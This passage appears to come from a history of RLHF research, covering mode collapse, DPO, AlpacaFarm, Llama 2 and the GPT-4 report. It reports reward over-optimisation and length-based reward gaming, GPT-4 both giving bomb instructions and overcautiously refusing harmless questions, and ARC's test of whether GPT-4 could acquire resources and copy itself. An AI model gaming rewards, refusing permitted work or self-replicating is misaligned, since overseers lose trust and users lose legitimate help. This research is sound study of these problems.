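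A published training method helps outsiders explain a model only if they know which model it produced. Janus's measurements of text-davinci-002 were as sound as before, but OpenAI had not trained that model with the InstructGPT method. The measurements were therefore not evidence about RLHF and could not support the argument that it makes models overconfident.

RLHF might still have been responsible indirectly. When asked which models had written the samples that people rated 7 out of 7, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably few or none from base models. If some of those were RLHF models that had already collapsed, text-davinci-002 could have acquired the same behavior by imitating their samples. Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, so outsiders could not tell whether this had happened.

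### Testing a model that did use RLHF

With text-davinci-003, outsiders could finally use a model made roughly as the paper described. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022), Leike called it largely equivalent to the InstructGPT models, though not identical. In March 2023, another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported the results when researchers there repeated some of Janus's experiments on text-davinci-003.

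They measured collapse by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options and low when it concentrates on a few:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i. If a model gave all 101 numbers from 0 to 100 the same chance, the entropy would be about 6.7 bits. If it gave one number 70 percent and divided the rest evenly, the entropy would be 2.9 bits. At 10 percent it would be 6.4 bits, so a mild preference barely lowers the entropy. The API returned probabilities for only some tokens, so the researchers had to put error bars on their figures for the others.

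On Janus's original prompt, text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97. The researchers then compared the base model, code-davinci-002, with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on four prompts, two of them from Janus's post. The base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. On a further prompt it had the lowest, although text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer that prompt with a number. The researchers concluded that FeedME probably did cause the collapse on Janus's two prompts, and said they knew of no strong argument for why RLHF should cause more collapse than ordinary fine-tuning.

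The four-prompt comparison is weaker than it looks. Its two new prompts imitated a Python session and a command line, and Janus had already reported that text-davinci-002 chose fairly evenly when the prompt looked like Python. The researchers acknowledged that these formats were unlike the prompts used in fine-tuning. They also acknowledged that early attempts to turn them into questions had not produced collapse either.

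The Conjecture researchers also retested one of Janus's stories, about a lawyer hired to represent LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers believed was sentient. Text-davinci-002 had kept making the narrator walk out. When the researchers gave the opening to davinci, somebody left in six of the first ten continuations, and three of the others got stuck in repetition. This suggests that the walkout came partly from the story and not only from the fine-tuning. But they ran the test at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more likely to produce its most probable continuation, and davinci was not the model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to make text-davinci-002. Commenters pointed out the same mix-up in the entropy comparison, and the researchers added code-davinci-002 to it. The problem affects Janus's random-number result less, because Janus had found that code-davinci-002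 and davinci usually gave very similar numbers.

The post cited the KL penalty, which keeps a model near its starting point, as a reason RLHF might preserve variety. But InstructGPT's penalty was light, and the researchers acknowledged that their mathematical bound might be too loose to matter in practice. They also suggested that text-davinci-003's variety counted against the idea that text-davinci-002 had collapsed because it was trained on samples from RLHF models. But text-davinci-003 came out eight months after text-davinci-002, so its variety is weak evidence about the older models that supplied those samples.

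One commenter had the opposite impression of the two models. After hours of generating Japanese verse, the commenter had found text-davinci-002 flexible but had not got one usable poem from text-davinci-003. The commenter suspected that next-token entropy was the wrong thing to measure, since a model can vary its wording and still end every story at a wedding. The post's author had tried to compare whole answers by converting their meaning into numbers, but gave up because the method rated similar answers as far apart.

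Researchers also used text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to argue about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT, which matters to anyone who worries that alignment research speeds up AI in general. In the 2023 discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, while another thought the improvement from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 was real but modest. Scale, which supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003, had found that the improvement depended on the task. When sorting 250 restaurant and shop reviews by sentiment, text-davinci-003 did slightly worse than its predecessor with four examples in the prompt (87.2 percent against 91.6) and more than 30 percent better with none. It also wrote answers about 65 percent longer. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the models might have differed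 in their data as well as their method, as OpenAI had warned.

### Whether OpenAI lied

In 2025 a LessWrong user accused OpenAI of lying about its research, saying it had presented models trained by supervised fine-tuning as products of RLHF. Another user replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but accepted that anyone who didn't read its documentation very carefully could easily misunderstand it. This user also accepted that the company had done little to correct the misunderstanding, although individual researchers had. Someone responded by challenging that user to name one person who had read the documentation correctly before the index came out, and argued that OpenAI had lied, or at the very least been extremely misleading, for ten months.

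The January announcement supports the milder charge. Its main text describes RLHF, calls the results InstructGPT and says that "these InstructGPT models" are now the default on the API. Taken alone, that last statement is false, but a footnote attached to it corrects it, which would be odd if OpenAI meant to deceive. Still, the footnote's phrase "slightly different" understates the change, since the method used drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also used the name loosely in the paper, where they mention in a footnote that "earlier versions of the InstructGPT models" on the API had learned only from demonstrations.

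One commenter on the Conjecture post was frustrated by how much energy people had spent guessing at OpenAI's methods, but thought that hiding the details might be for the best overall. Another replied that everything should have been open from the start.

### The same question with the training data in hand

A commenter on Janus's correction suggested that a better experiment would be to train several models by different methods on data whose origin is known. Three years later, outsiders could do something close to that with Olmo 3, a family of open models, because the Allen Institute for AI had published the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) took 13 of these copies, collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

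Two versions of the model, Think and Instruct, went through the same three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning removed 62 percent of the base model's variety in Think and 38 percent in Instruct. Preference training removed another 4 points in Think and 23 in Instruct. Reinforcement learning then restored 4 points in Think but removed another 5 in Instruct. A third group of models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93 percent of the variety. This doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of lost variety, because the reinforcement learning mostly rewarded answers that a computer could check rather than answers that people liked.

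Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at the first stage to the data. Think was trained on the output of two other models, and Instruct on a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning began from the already narrowed Think model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently tend towards collapse. Depending on the model and the dataset, answers can be too alike or too varied, and more fine-tuning can correct either problem.

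Text-davinci-002's training data resembled Think's and included top-rated answers from earlier OpenAI models. The choice of samples may therefore have narrowed the model's outputs more than the training method did. To find out, an outsider would need those samples, or at least a list of the models that produced them, and OpenAI has published neither.

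## What academics did with the preference-training recipe

Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the InstructGPT training, because OpenAI had kept the prompts, comparisons and weights private. Outsiders could still apply the method to other models. The paper came out in March 2022, and two of the academic projects that did most with preference training, AlpacaFarm and direct preference optimization (DPO), followed 14 months later, in May 2023.

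### What the delay was waiting for

Academics had public human comparisons to work with from April 2022, when Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, released its own. Anthropic described its version of RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which also reports a regularity that the InstructGPT paper does not mention. The reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence.

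A good small base model took longer to appear. Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. According to *LLaMA* (2023), the version with 13 billion weights outperforms GPT-3, which is more than ten times larger, and Meta trained it only on publicly available data. A university group could now fine-tune a model with GPT-3's level of ability. Earlier open models, including GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion weights, were weaker.

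Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, named three other obstacles: human comparisons cost too much, researchers had no trustworthy way to evaluate the results, and nobody had published working code to compare against. They also complained that the process was poorly understood because companies had published so little about their training methods, and cited the confusion over which of OpenAI's models had used PPO.

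The academics' own accounts suggest that money was not the main problem. They paid crowdworkers $3,000 for comparisons on 10,000 instructions and $242 for each human evaluation of a model. Most of their training runs took less than two hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors. A well-funded laboratory could have afforded all of this in 2022, although the evaluation bill grows with every change to the method.

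ChatGPT was released in November 2022, LLaMA in February 2023, and GPT-4 in March 2023. Many researchers soon used GPT-4 as a cheap way to judge other models' answers. Any of the three releases could explain why so much outside work appeared that spring, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell their effects apart.

### AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues, at Stanford and the University of Toronto, wanted other researchers to be able to test training methods without paying human raters each time. They prompted OpenAI's models to act as 13 different raters. A thousand comparisons from these simulated raters cost about $6, compared with $300 from crowdworkers. The simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people 65 percent of the time, while a fourth person agreed with that majority 66 percent of the time.

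They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on 10,000 instructions with answers, and tried several ways of improving it with comparisons. They split their data in about the same proportions as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The table shows how often people preferred each model's answer to one from text-davinci-003.

| Model | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| LLaMA, no fine-tuning | 6.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 44.3% |
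| SFT, then imitating the better answer in each pair | 37.9% |
| SFT, then choosing the best of 1,024 answers with a reward model | 50.7% |
| SFT, then PPO with a reward model | 55.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning gave most of the improvement, but PPO added 11 points. The third row is relevant to the old argument about text-davinci-002, because imitating preferred answers is a simple version of FeedME, the method OpenAI had used for that model. With the base model and the comparisons held constant, it made the model slightly worse. OpenAI's FeedME was more selective, keeping only answers with full marks, so this is not a direct test of it. Still, nobody could make this kind of controlled comparison with OpenAI's own models.

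PPO's score should be discounted somewhat, because the crowdworkers and the simulated raters both liked longer answers, and the answers grew longer with training. People preferred the PPO model to ChatGPT, but only because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short. In a similar test without that limit, ChatGPT won 89 percent of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44 percent of its own.

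The more interesting result for alignment concerns over-optimisation, where a model's reward-model score keeps rising while people like its answers less. When Dubois and colleagues trained on human comparisons, win rates rose and then fell. Win rates did not fall when the only rater was GPT-4 with a single prompt, which was much more consistent than people are. The decline returned when they used all 13 simulated raters and flipped a quarter of the choices at random. Dubois and colleagues suspect that disagreement among human raters makes the reward model worse and so easier to exploit. A researcher who tested RLHF with only the consistent AI rater would have wrongly concluded that it is safe to train for much longer.

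### Direct preference optimization

InstructGPT's method needs a reward model and then a round of reinforcement learning, which is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a model can learn from the comparisons directly, with neither. The argument starts from InstructGPT's penalised objective, without the pretraining term:

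maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. The Stanford team credits the objective to two papers led by Natasha Jaques, from 2017 and 2020, rather than to InstructGPT. They credit the wider procedure to the 2019 work of Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI.

Writing out the KL divergence as an average log ratio and dividing the objective by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

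minimise E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y) / β ]

Now write π* for the model in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 result:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Put in terms of π*, the quantity to minimise for each prompt becomes

KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x)

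The second part does not depend on π, so training cannot change it. The first part is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical. The best possible model is therefore π*.

The result is not much use on its own, because nobody can add up Z(x) over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

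The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels out. What is left contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Replacing π* with the model in training, π_θ, and taking minus the logarithm gives the DPO loss:

loss(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

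This is InstructGPT's reward-model loss for a single pair, with β log(π_θ / π_ref) in place of the score.

A simple example shows that the difference in reward can be recovered from the probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives each of two possible answers a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The first answer's weight grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so π* gives the answers probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The reverse calculation, 0.5 × [log(0.88/0.5) − log(0.12/0.5)], gives about 1, the original difference in reward.

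DPO training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It changes the model most on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The team found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also shows only that the two methods have the same optimum, which real training runs don't reach. During training, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO keeps generating new answers and scoring them.

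For two of the three tasks, the team trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and GPT-J to summarize Reddit posts, using comparisons OpenAI had released in 2020 for the summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time and PPO's did so 57 percent of the time. In a separate test, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36 percent of comparisons and PPO's in 26 percent.

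The third task was dialogue, using Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two answers, one of which a person had marked as better. The comparison with PPO is weak here because the team could not find any settings at which a PPO model, trained by someone else on the same data, beat an untuned base model. As a rough substitute for PPO, they used a reward model to pick the best of 128 answers.

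Other researchers took up DPO quickly. Dubois and colleagues added it to AlpacaFarm, where it tied with PPO at 46.8 percent in simulated ratings. By 2025 DPO had its own literature. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same derivation and describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable than RLHF.

### Llama 2

In July 2023 Meta published a detailed account of preference training and the resulting weights. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Llama 2* that the fine-tuning of closed products such as ChatGPT was "often not transparent or easily reproducible", and that this limited progress in alignment research. Meta released base models and chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. It withheld a 34-billion version because it lacked the time to test its safety properly.

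Meta's method for Llama 2 differed from InstructGPT's. Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts and compared only two answers to each, which gave a wider range of prompts than ranking up to nine answers, as InstructGPT's annotators did. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons but stopped at 27,540 written demonstrations, after it found that the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators'. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. Annotators also recorded how much better the preferred answer was, and the training loss pushed the two answers' scores further apart when the difference was large.

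These reward models were not very accurate. On Meta's own helpfulness test, the helpfulness model picked the answer the annotator preferred 63 percent of the time. It agreed with the annotator 81 percent of the time when the annotator had called one answer significantly better, but only 55 percent, not far above chance, when the annotator saw almost no difference.

In its first four rounds of RLHF, Meta generated several answers to each prompt, chose the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. Only after that did it add PPO on top of this procedure. The third-round model was worse at writing rhymes, which Meta fixed by bringing back the best answers from earlier rounds. Meta sampled answers only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on them. Outside researchers who find the same odd habit in all three sizes therefore have a possible explanation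 that they could not have learned from the weights alone.

Touvron and colleagues say that their basic reward-model loss is consistent with the InstructGPT paper. They first trained their reward models on about 1.5 million comparisons collected by others, and kept some of these in the final training mix. The safety reward model was trained on all of Anthropic's harmlessness data.

### Rewards for length

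Several teams, including OpenAI's in 2020, had noticed that RLHF makes answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from the added length. They trained 7-billion-weight LLaMA models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. The first, from OpenAI's WebGPT project, contained people's choices between answers to open-ended questions. The second used votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange. The third, RLCD, consisted of dialogues in which a model had written one deliberately worse answer.

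To separate the effect of length from other factors, they grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. They also ran PPO with the learned reward model replaced by a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen target length. Finally, they generated eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
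|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward for length alone did about as well as a reward learned from preferences. The training must have done more than add words, because on WebGPT the models trained for length gave shorter answers than those chosen by picking the longest of eight (118 tokens against 141) and still won more often. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so longer answers had to include more content. Without the penalty, the win rate fell from 56 percent to 53.

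Singhal and colleagues traced the problem to the reward models. When they balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers were no more likely to win, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5 percent to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned little apart from length. They tried a stronger KL penalty, a direct penalty for length and several other remedies, but none worked on all three datasets.

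AlpacaFarm's simulated raters judged these tests and may themselves favour long answers, so the win rates are less reliable than the measurements of reward. The results also apply to small models with modest datasets. Anyone with InstructGPT's reward model could easily test whether it had the same weakness, but OpenAI never released it.

### A catalogue of limits

By mid-2023, enough work on RLHF was public for a large group of mostly academic researchers to survey its faults. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts these faults by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. It also separates problems that better practice could fix from "fundamental" ones, which need another method or an additional safeguard.

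Careless raters are a problem of the first kind, since more time, better pay and closer checking would help. The limits of human judgement are a problem of the second kind. The survey cites an experiment in which people looked for errors in a model's summaries, with no time limit, and missed more than half of the critical ones. Raters can't penalise errors they don't notice, and this problem will get worse as models take on harder work. RLHF can also add to the problem because it trains models to produce what people approve of, including confident wrong answers if those win approval.

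The main difficulty with the reward model is that a single score must represent many people. When raters disagree, the usual loss treats the minority's choices as noise, so the model learns what the majority prefers. The policy can behave well on the prompts it trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, which is one reason jailbreaks work. RLHF seems to improve average behaviour, but Casper and colleagues considered its effect on the worst cases unclear.

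The survey uses details from the InstructGPT paper that would have been unavailable if OpenAI had published only the model's scores. Other researchers had found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. Casper and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they pointed to the paper's account of how OpenAI had chosen its contractors and where they came from. They also noted that nobody had published research on how the wording of raters' instructions affects the result, although OpenAI suspected that its own instructions had caused InstructGPT to hedge.

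The survey ends with a list of what developers should disclose about RLHF. It includes how they chose and trained raters, picked examples, checked quality, and tested the reward model and the final model, as well as which loss they used. The InstructGPT paper covers much of this. If publishing a detail might help someone build a dangerous system, the survey suggests sharing it privately with auditors.

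### What a written recipe leaves out

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work, gives examples of what even a careful paper omits. The researchers had OpenAI's data, model and some of its code, but still had to guess at several steps. They chose summaries over InstructGPT's broader tasks because summaries are short and easy to judge.

The researchers had to infer how OpenAI got its released model to end every summary within 48 tokens. The reward model gives a meaningful score only at a special marker that ends the text. Ziegler and colleagues had described in 2019 giving a fixed reward of −1 to any summary without this marker, so the researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably done the same. They also inferred that OpenAI had reused its prompts, since the paper reports a million training episodes but the dataset has only 116,722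 prompts.

A common way of padding text can cause a related problem. Programs add filler to short texts so that all the texts have the same length, and many programmers use the end marker as the filler. Training then ignores the real end markers along with the filler, so the model never learns to stop. Anyone who made this mistake might wrongly blame RLHF for the model's long, rambling answers.

The 2020 paper and its code also differ on the reward model's initial weights. The paper gives their spread as 1/(d + 1), where d is the width of the network, while the code uses the square root of that. The reproduction calls this a minor typo. The difference may only be notation, with the paper giving a variance and the code a standard deviation, but a reader without the code could not have known which to use.

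The team trained every model four times with different random seeds and found that the method can be unreliable for small models. In two runs, models with 1 billion weights drifted far from their starting point and began to write whole sentences without spaces between the words. These models earned higher rewards than the others, but an AI judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time.

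The same project tested whether DPO works as a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues had proved that the DPO formula can represent the same preferences as a separate reward model. But given the same comparisons in the same order, DPO predicted people's choices less accurately than a separate reward model did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds.

### The paper, the weights or the data

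All of these experiments needed a model that the researchers could train, which at first seems to make a strong case for open weights. The table lists what four of them used.

| Work | Starting weights | Comparisons | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | LLaMA | Crowdworkers and simulated raters | People and OpenAI models |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia | OpenAI (2020), Anthropic (2022), a sentiment classifier | People and GPT-4 |
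| Singhal and colleagues | LLaMA | OpenAI's WebGPT, Stack Exchange, RLCD | Simulated raters (OpenAI models) |
| *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* | Pythia | OpenAI (2020) | OpenAI models |

LLaMA mattered less than its fame suggests. DPO, probably the most influential of the four, did not use it. The summarisation experiment in that paper used an open model from 2021 and comparisons from 2020, so a team with the idea could have run it before the InstructGPT paper came out, with people as judges instead of GPT-4. Public comparisons deserve at least as much credit as LLaMA. Three of the four projects used data that OpenAI had released from earlier work, and none could use InstructGPT's. All four also used OpenAI's closed models as judges, so API access helped even in research on open models.

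None of the four strictly needed the InstructGPT paper. The loss and the penalised objective were already public, and the reproduction filled gaps in the 2020 paper with help from code OpenAI had released in 2019. The InstructGPT paper supplied a reason to work on general instruction-following, a template that AlpacaFarm copied down to the proportions of its data, and facts about the contractors that critics could use. If OpenAI had published nothing in 2022, Anthropic's paper the next month would have contained much of the same information. The weights and comparisons would have been harder to replace, since an academic group can rewrite a training program but can't pretrain a model like LLaMA.

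*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano's January 2023 defence of his own work on the method, deals with a similar question about what would have happened anyway. Christiano also warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment. Critics replied that RLHF had helped to make ChatGPT a success and had drawn billions of dollars into AI. One participant in the discussion thought the method would probably have been developed anyway, because the team behind ChatGPT would have done "this or something else equally good". If so, publishing RLHF did less harm than the critics feared and also deserves less credit for the research that followed.

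### Open training from start to finish

Meta released Llama 2 as a base model and a chat model and described the steps between them, but it did not release its preference comparisons. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has since released more. Its Tülu 3, released in November 2024, starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 weights and comes with the fine-tuning data, code and settings. Olmo 3, released a year later, is open from pretraining onwards.

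Both projects follow supervised fine-tuning with DPO, whereas InstructGPT trained a reward model. They use reinforcement learning mainly for tasks with answers that a program can check.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras relied on this openness in their 2026 study of how models lose variety in their answers. With only a base model and a finished one, as with Llama 2, they could have measured the total loss but not identified which stage caused it. They also needed the training data to suggest why one version of Olmo 3 lost more variety during fine-tuning than the other. Because the data and the base model are both public, anyone who doubts their explanation can fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each version's data and compare the results.

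## The GPT-4 report of March 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than three weeks after Meta released LLaMA to researchers. GPT-4 accepted images as well as text. On a simulated bar exam it scored around the top tenth of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. OpenAI published its 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) with the announcement. The report states on its second page that "this report contains no further details about the architecture (including model size)". In the same sentence, OpenAI also declines to give details of the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models.

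### What OpenAI withheld

| | GPT-3 and InstructGPT papers | GPT-4 report |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Architecture | 96 layers, with their widths | A "Transformer-style model" |
| Pretraining data | Five sources and their shares | Public and licensed data |
| Pretraining compute | 3.14 × 10²³ operations | Withheld |
| Fine-tuning steps | Demonstrations, reward model, PPO | The same, plus rule-based rewards |
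| Amount of human feedback | Number of prompts at each step | Withheld |
| Source of the feedback | About 40 contractors, via Upwork and Scale AI | Withheld |

OpenAI disclosed more of the training method than its statement about withheld details suggests. The system card, which is the second part of the document, describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards. It also says that OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 in the same three steps as InstructGPT. It cites the InstructGPT paper for the method but gives none of the settings.

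OpenAI's staff gave a few more details in interviews. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe...'*, reports that Jakub Pachocki credited some of GPT-4's accuracy to its greater size and larger training set, though how much bigger it was than its predecessor is unknown. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the alignment team, said that some of the human feedback came from ChatGPT's users.

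The last two rows of the table are not on OpenAI's list of withheld items, unless the words "or similar" at the end of the list cover them. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) later reviewed GPT-4's documentation item by item. Its *OpenAI* (2024) gives zero for disclosing who employed the people who produced training data, where they lived, what they earned and what instructions they had. Critics of RLHF could draw on the InstructGPT paper's account of its contractors, but they had no similar account for GPT-4.

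OpenAI also said it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Because OpenAI meant to share these details privately, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did. In May 2024, 14 months later, Stanford CRFM still gave GPT-4 zero for size, architecture, compute, hardware and data sources, each time citing the report's sentence about withholding details. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* mentions a range of outside partners who have tested its models since GPT-4's launch, but people can test a model without learning how its developer made it. OpenAI does not appear to have named anyone who received the technical details, or to have published any advice that resulted.

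### Predictions from small models

The most technical part of the report is about scaling. OpenAI could not afford to train a model of GPT-4's size several times to find the best settings, so it built a training system that behaves predictably across a wide range of sizes. To check the system, it predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models with this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

In the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. OpenAI fitted a, b and c to models trained with at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on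 its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's loss matched the prediction almost exactly.

OpenAI published the graph without giving away the compute. The horizontal axis shows each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 sits at 1. Write C₄ for GPT-4's true compute and x for the fraction C/C₄. Then

L = a(C₄x)^b + c = (aC₄^b)x^b + c

The curve has the same shape as before, with the same b and c, but the number in front has changed from a to aC₄^b. A reader can measure that product from the graph, since it is the height of the curve above c at x = 1, but cannot split it into a and C₄. Suppose b is −0.1 and the product is 0.25. If GPT-4 took 10²⁵ operations, a would be about 79. If it took 10²⁶, a would be about 100. Both pairs of values give the same curve. A single absolute compute figure would be enough to reveal C₄. If OpenAI had mentioned that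 the model at x = 1/10,000 took 2 × 10²¹ operations, anyone could have multiplied by 10,000 to get GPT-4's total.

OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write computer programs, using a test called HumanEval:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of successful attempts at a problem, E is the average over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The small models this time used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. According to the report, the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. This graph also sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so C₄ is again absorbed into α.

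Forecasts like these help with safety because a developer who knows roughly what a model will be able to do can prepare before training it. OpenAI hoped that registering them in advance would become a common goal in the field. But outsiders first saw the forecasts together with the results, so they had to take OpenAI's word that it had made them beforehand. They also couldn't place their own models on the loss curve without the test code or the compute scale. The report also includes an ability that extrapolation had failed to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had got worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

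### GPT-4 before and after human feedback

When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80 percent, about 80 percent of them are right. OpenAI used part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to measure GPT-4's calibration before and after fine-tuning, using the probabilities the model gave to options A, B, C and D. The average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before fine-tuning and 7.4 points afterwards.

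This bears on the question Janus had raised four months earlier about text-davinci-002, whether RLHF makes models overconfident. OpenAI's evidence is better than Janus's in one respect, because OpenAI had the same model before and after training and knew what the training was. But it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the "after" model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and the extra safety training, and the report has no measurements from the stages in between. There is also a fairly innocent explanation. If a model is rewarded for giving the answer people will rate highest, and it estimates that A is 80 percent likely, it should choose A nearly every time. That would make its token probabilities a poor guide to its uncertainty without making its answers worse.

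On multiple-choice exams, the GPT-4 base model and the fine-tuned model did equally well on average. *GPT4*, a review written that month by a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, cited a similar statement by OpenAI as confirmation that RLHF is "a style transfer". This is somewhat overstated, because on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF.

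### Rewards from written rules

The InstructGPT paper had included a sample of the model giving advice on shoplifting, and had noted that the models hedged too much. An early version of GPT-4 had both kinds of fault, outlining how to make a bomb but refusing to say where to buy cheap cigarettes. OpenAI blamed its instructions to human raters, which had not said clearly enough what to prefer.

OpenAI's remedy was what it called rule-based reward models, each of which was GPT-4 with a written rubric. The model read an answer, usually along with the prompt, and sorted it into a category, such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive or rambling refusal, a harmful answer, or a safe answer that was not a refusal. During PPO, OpenAI used these labels on some of the prompts to give GPT-4 extra reward for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe. To help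 GPT-4 tell the two apart, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that looked as similar as possible, and then checked that GPT-4 did not refuse them.

The system card includes an example of a rubric, so other developers could copy the idea, but it omits details they would need to reproduce the balance between rules and human preferences. OpenAI says it rewrote some human comparisons that conflicted with the rules and calculated how heavily to weight the rules against the reward model's "undesired preferences". It did not publish the calculation or the weights.

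GPT-4 complied with forbidden requests 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5 and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive subjects, such as medical advice, 29 percent more often. Outsiders can't repeat these tests. Stanford CRFM gave no credit for them because OpenAI had not described the prompts precisely enough.

OpenAI described another technique in enough detail for others to try. To reduce invented facts, it had GPT-4 answer a prompt, list anything invented in the answer, rewrite the answer without those inventions, and check the new version. If the new version passed, OpenAI kept the two answers as a comparison, with the corrected one marked as better. If not, the process repeated up to five times. These comparisons went into the reward model's training data alongside those made by people.

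### The system card and Evals

From August 2022, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test versions of GPT-4, in fields that included cybersecurity, biological risk and AI alignment. Their findings make up much of the system card. One group, the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), investigated whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself to new computers. ARC gave the model a program for running code, a way to delegate tasks to copies of itself, and a little money.

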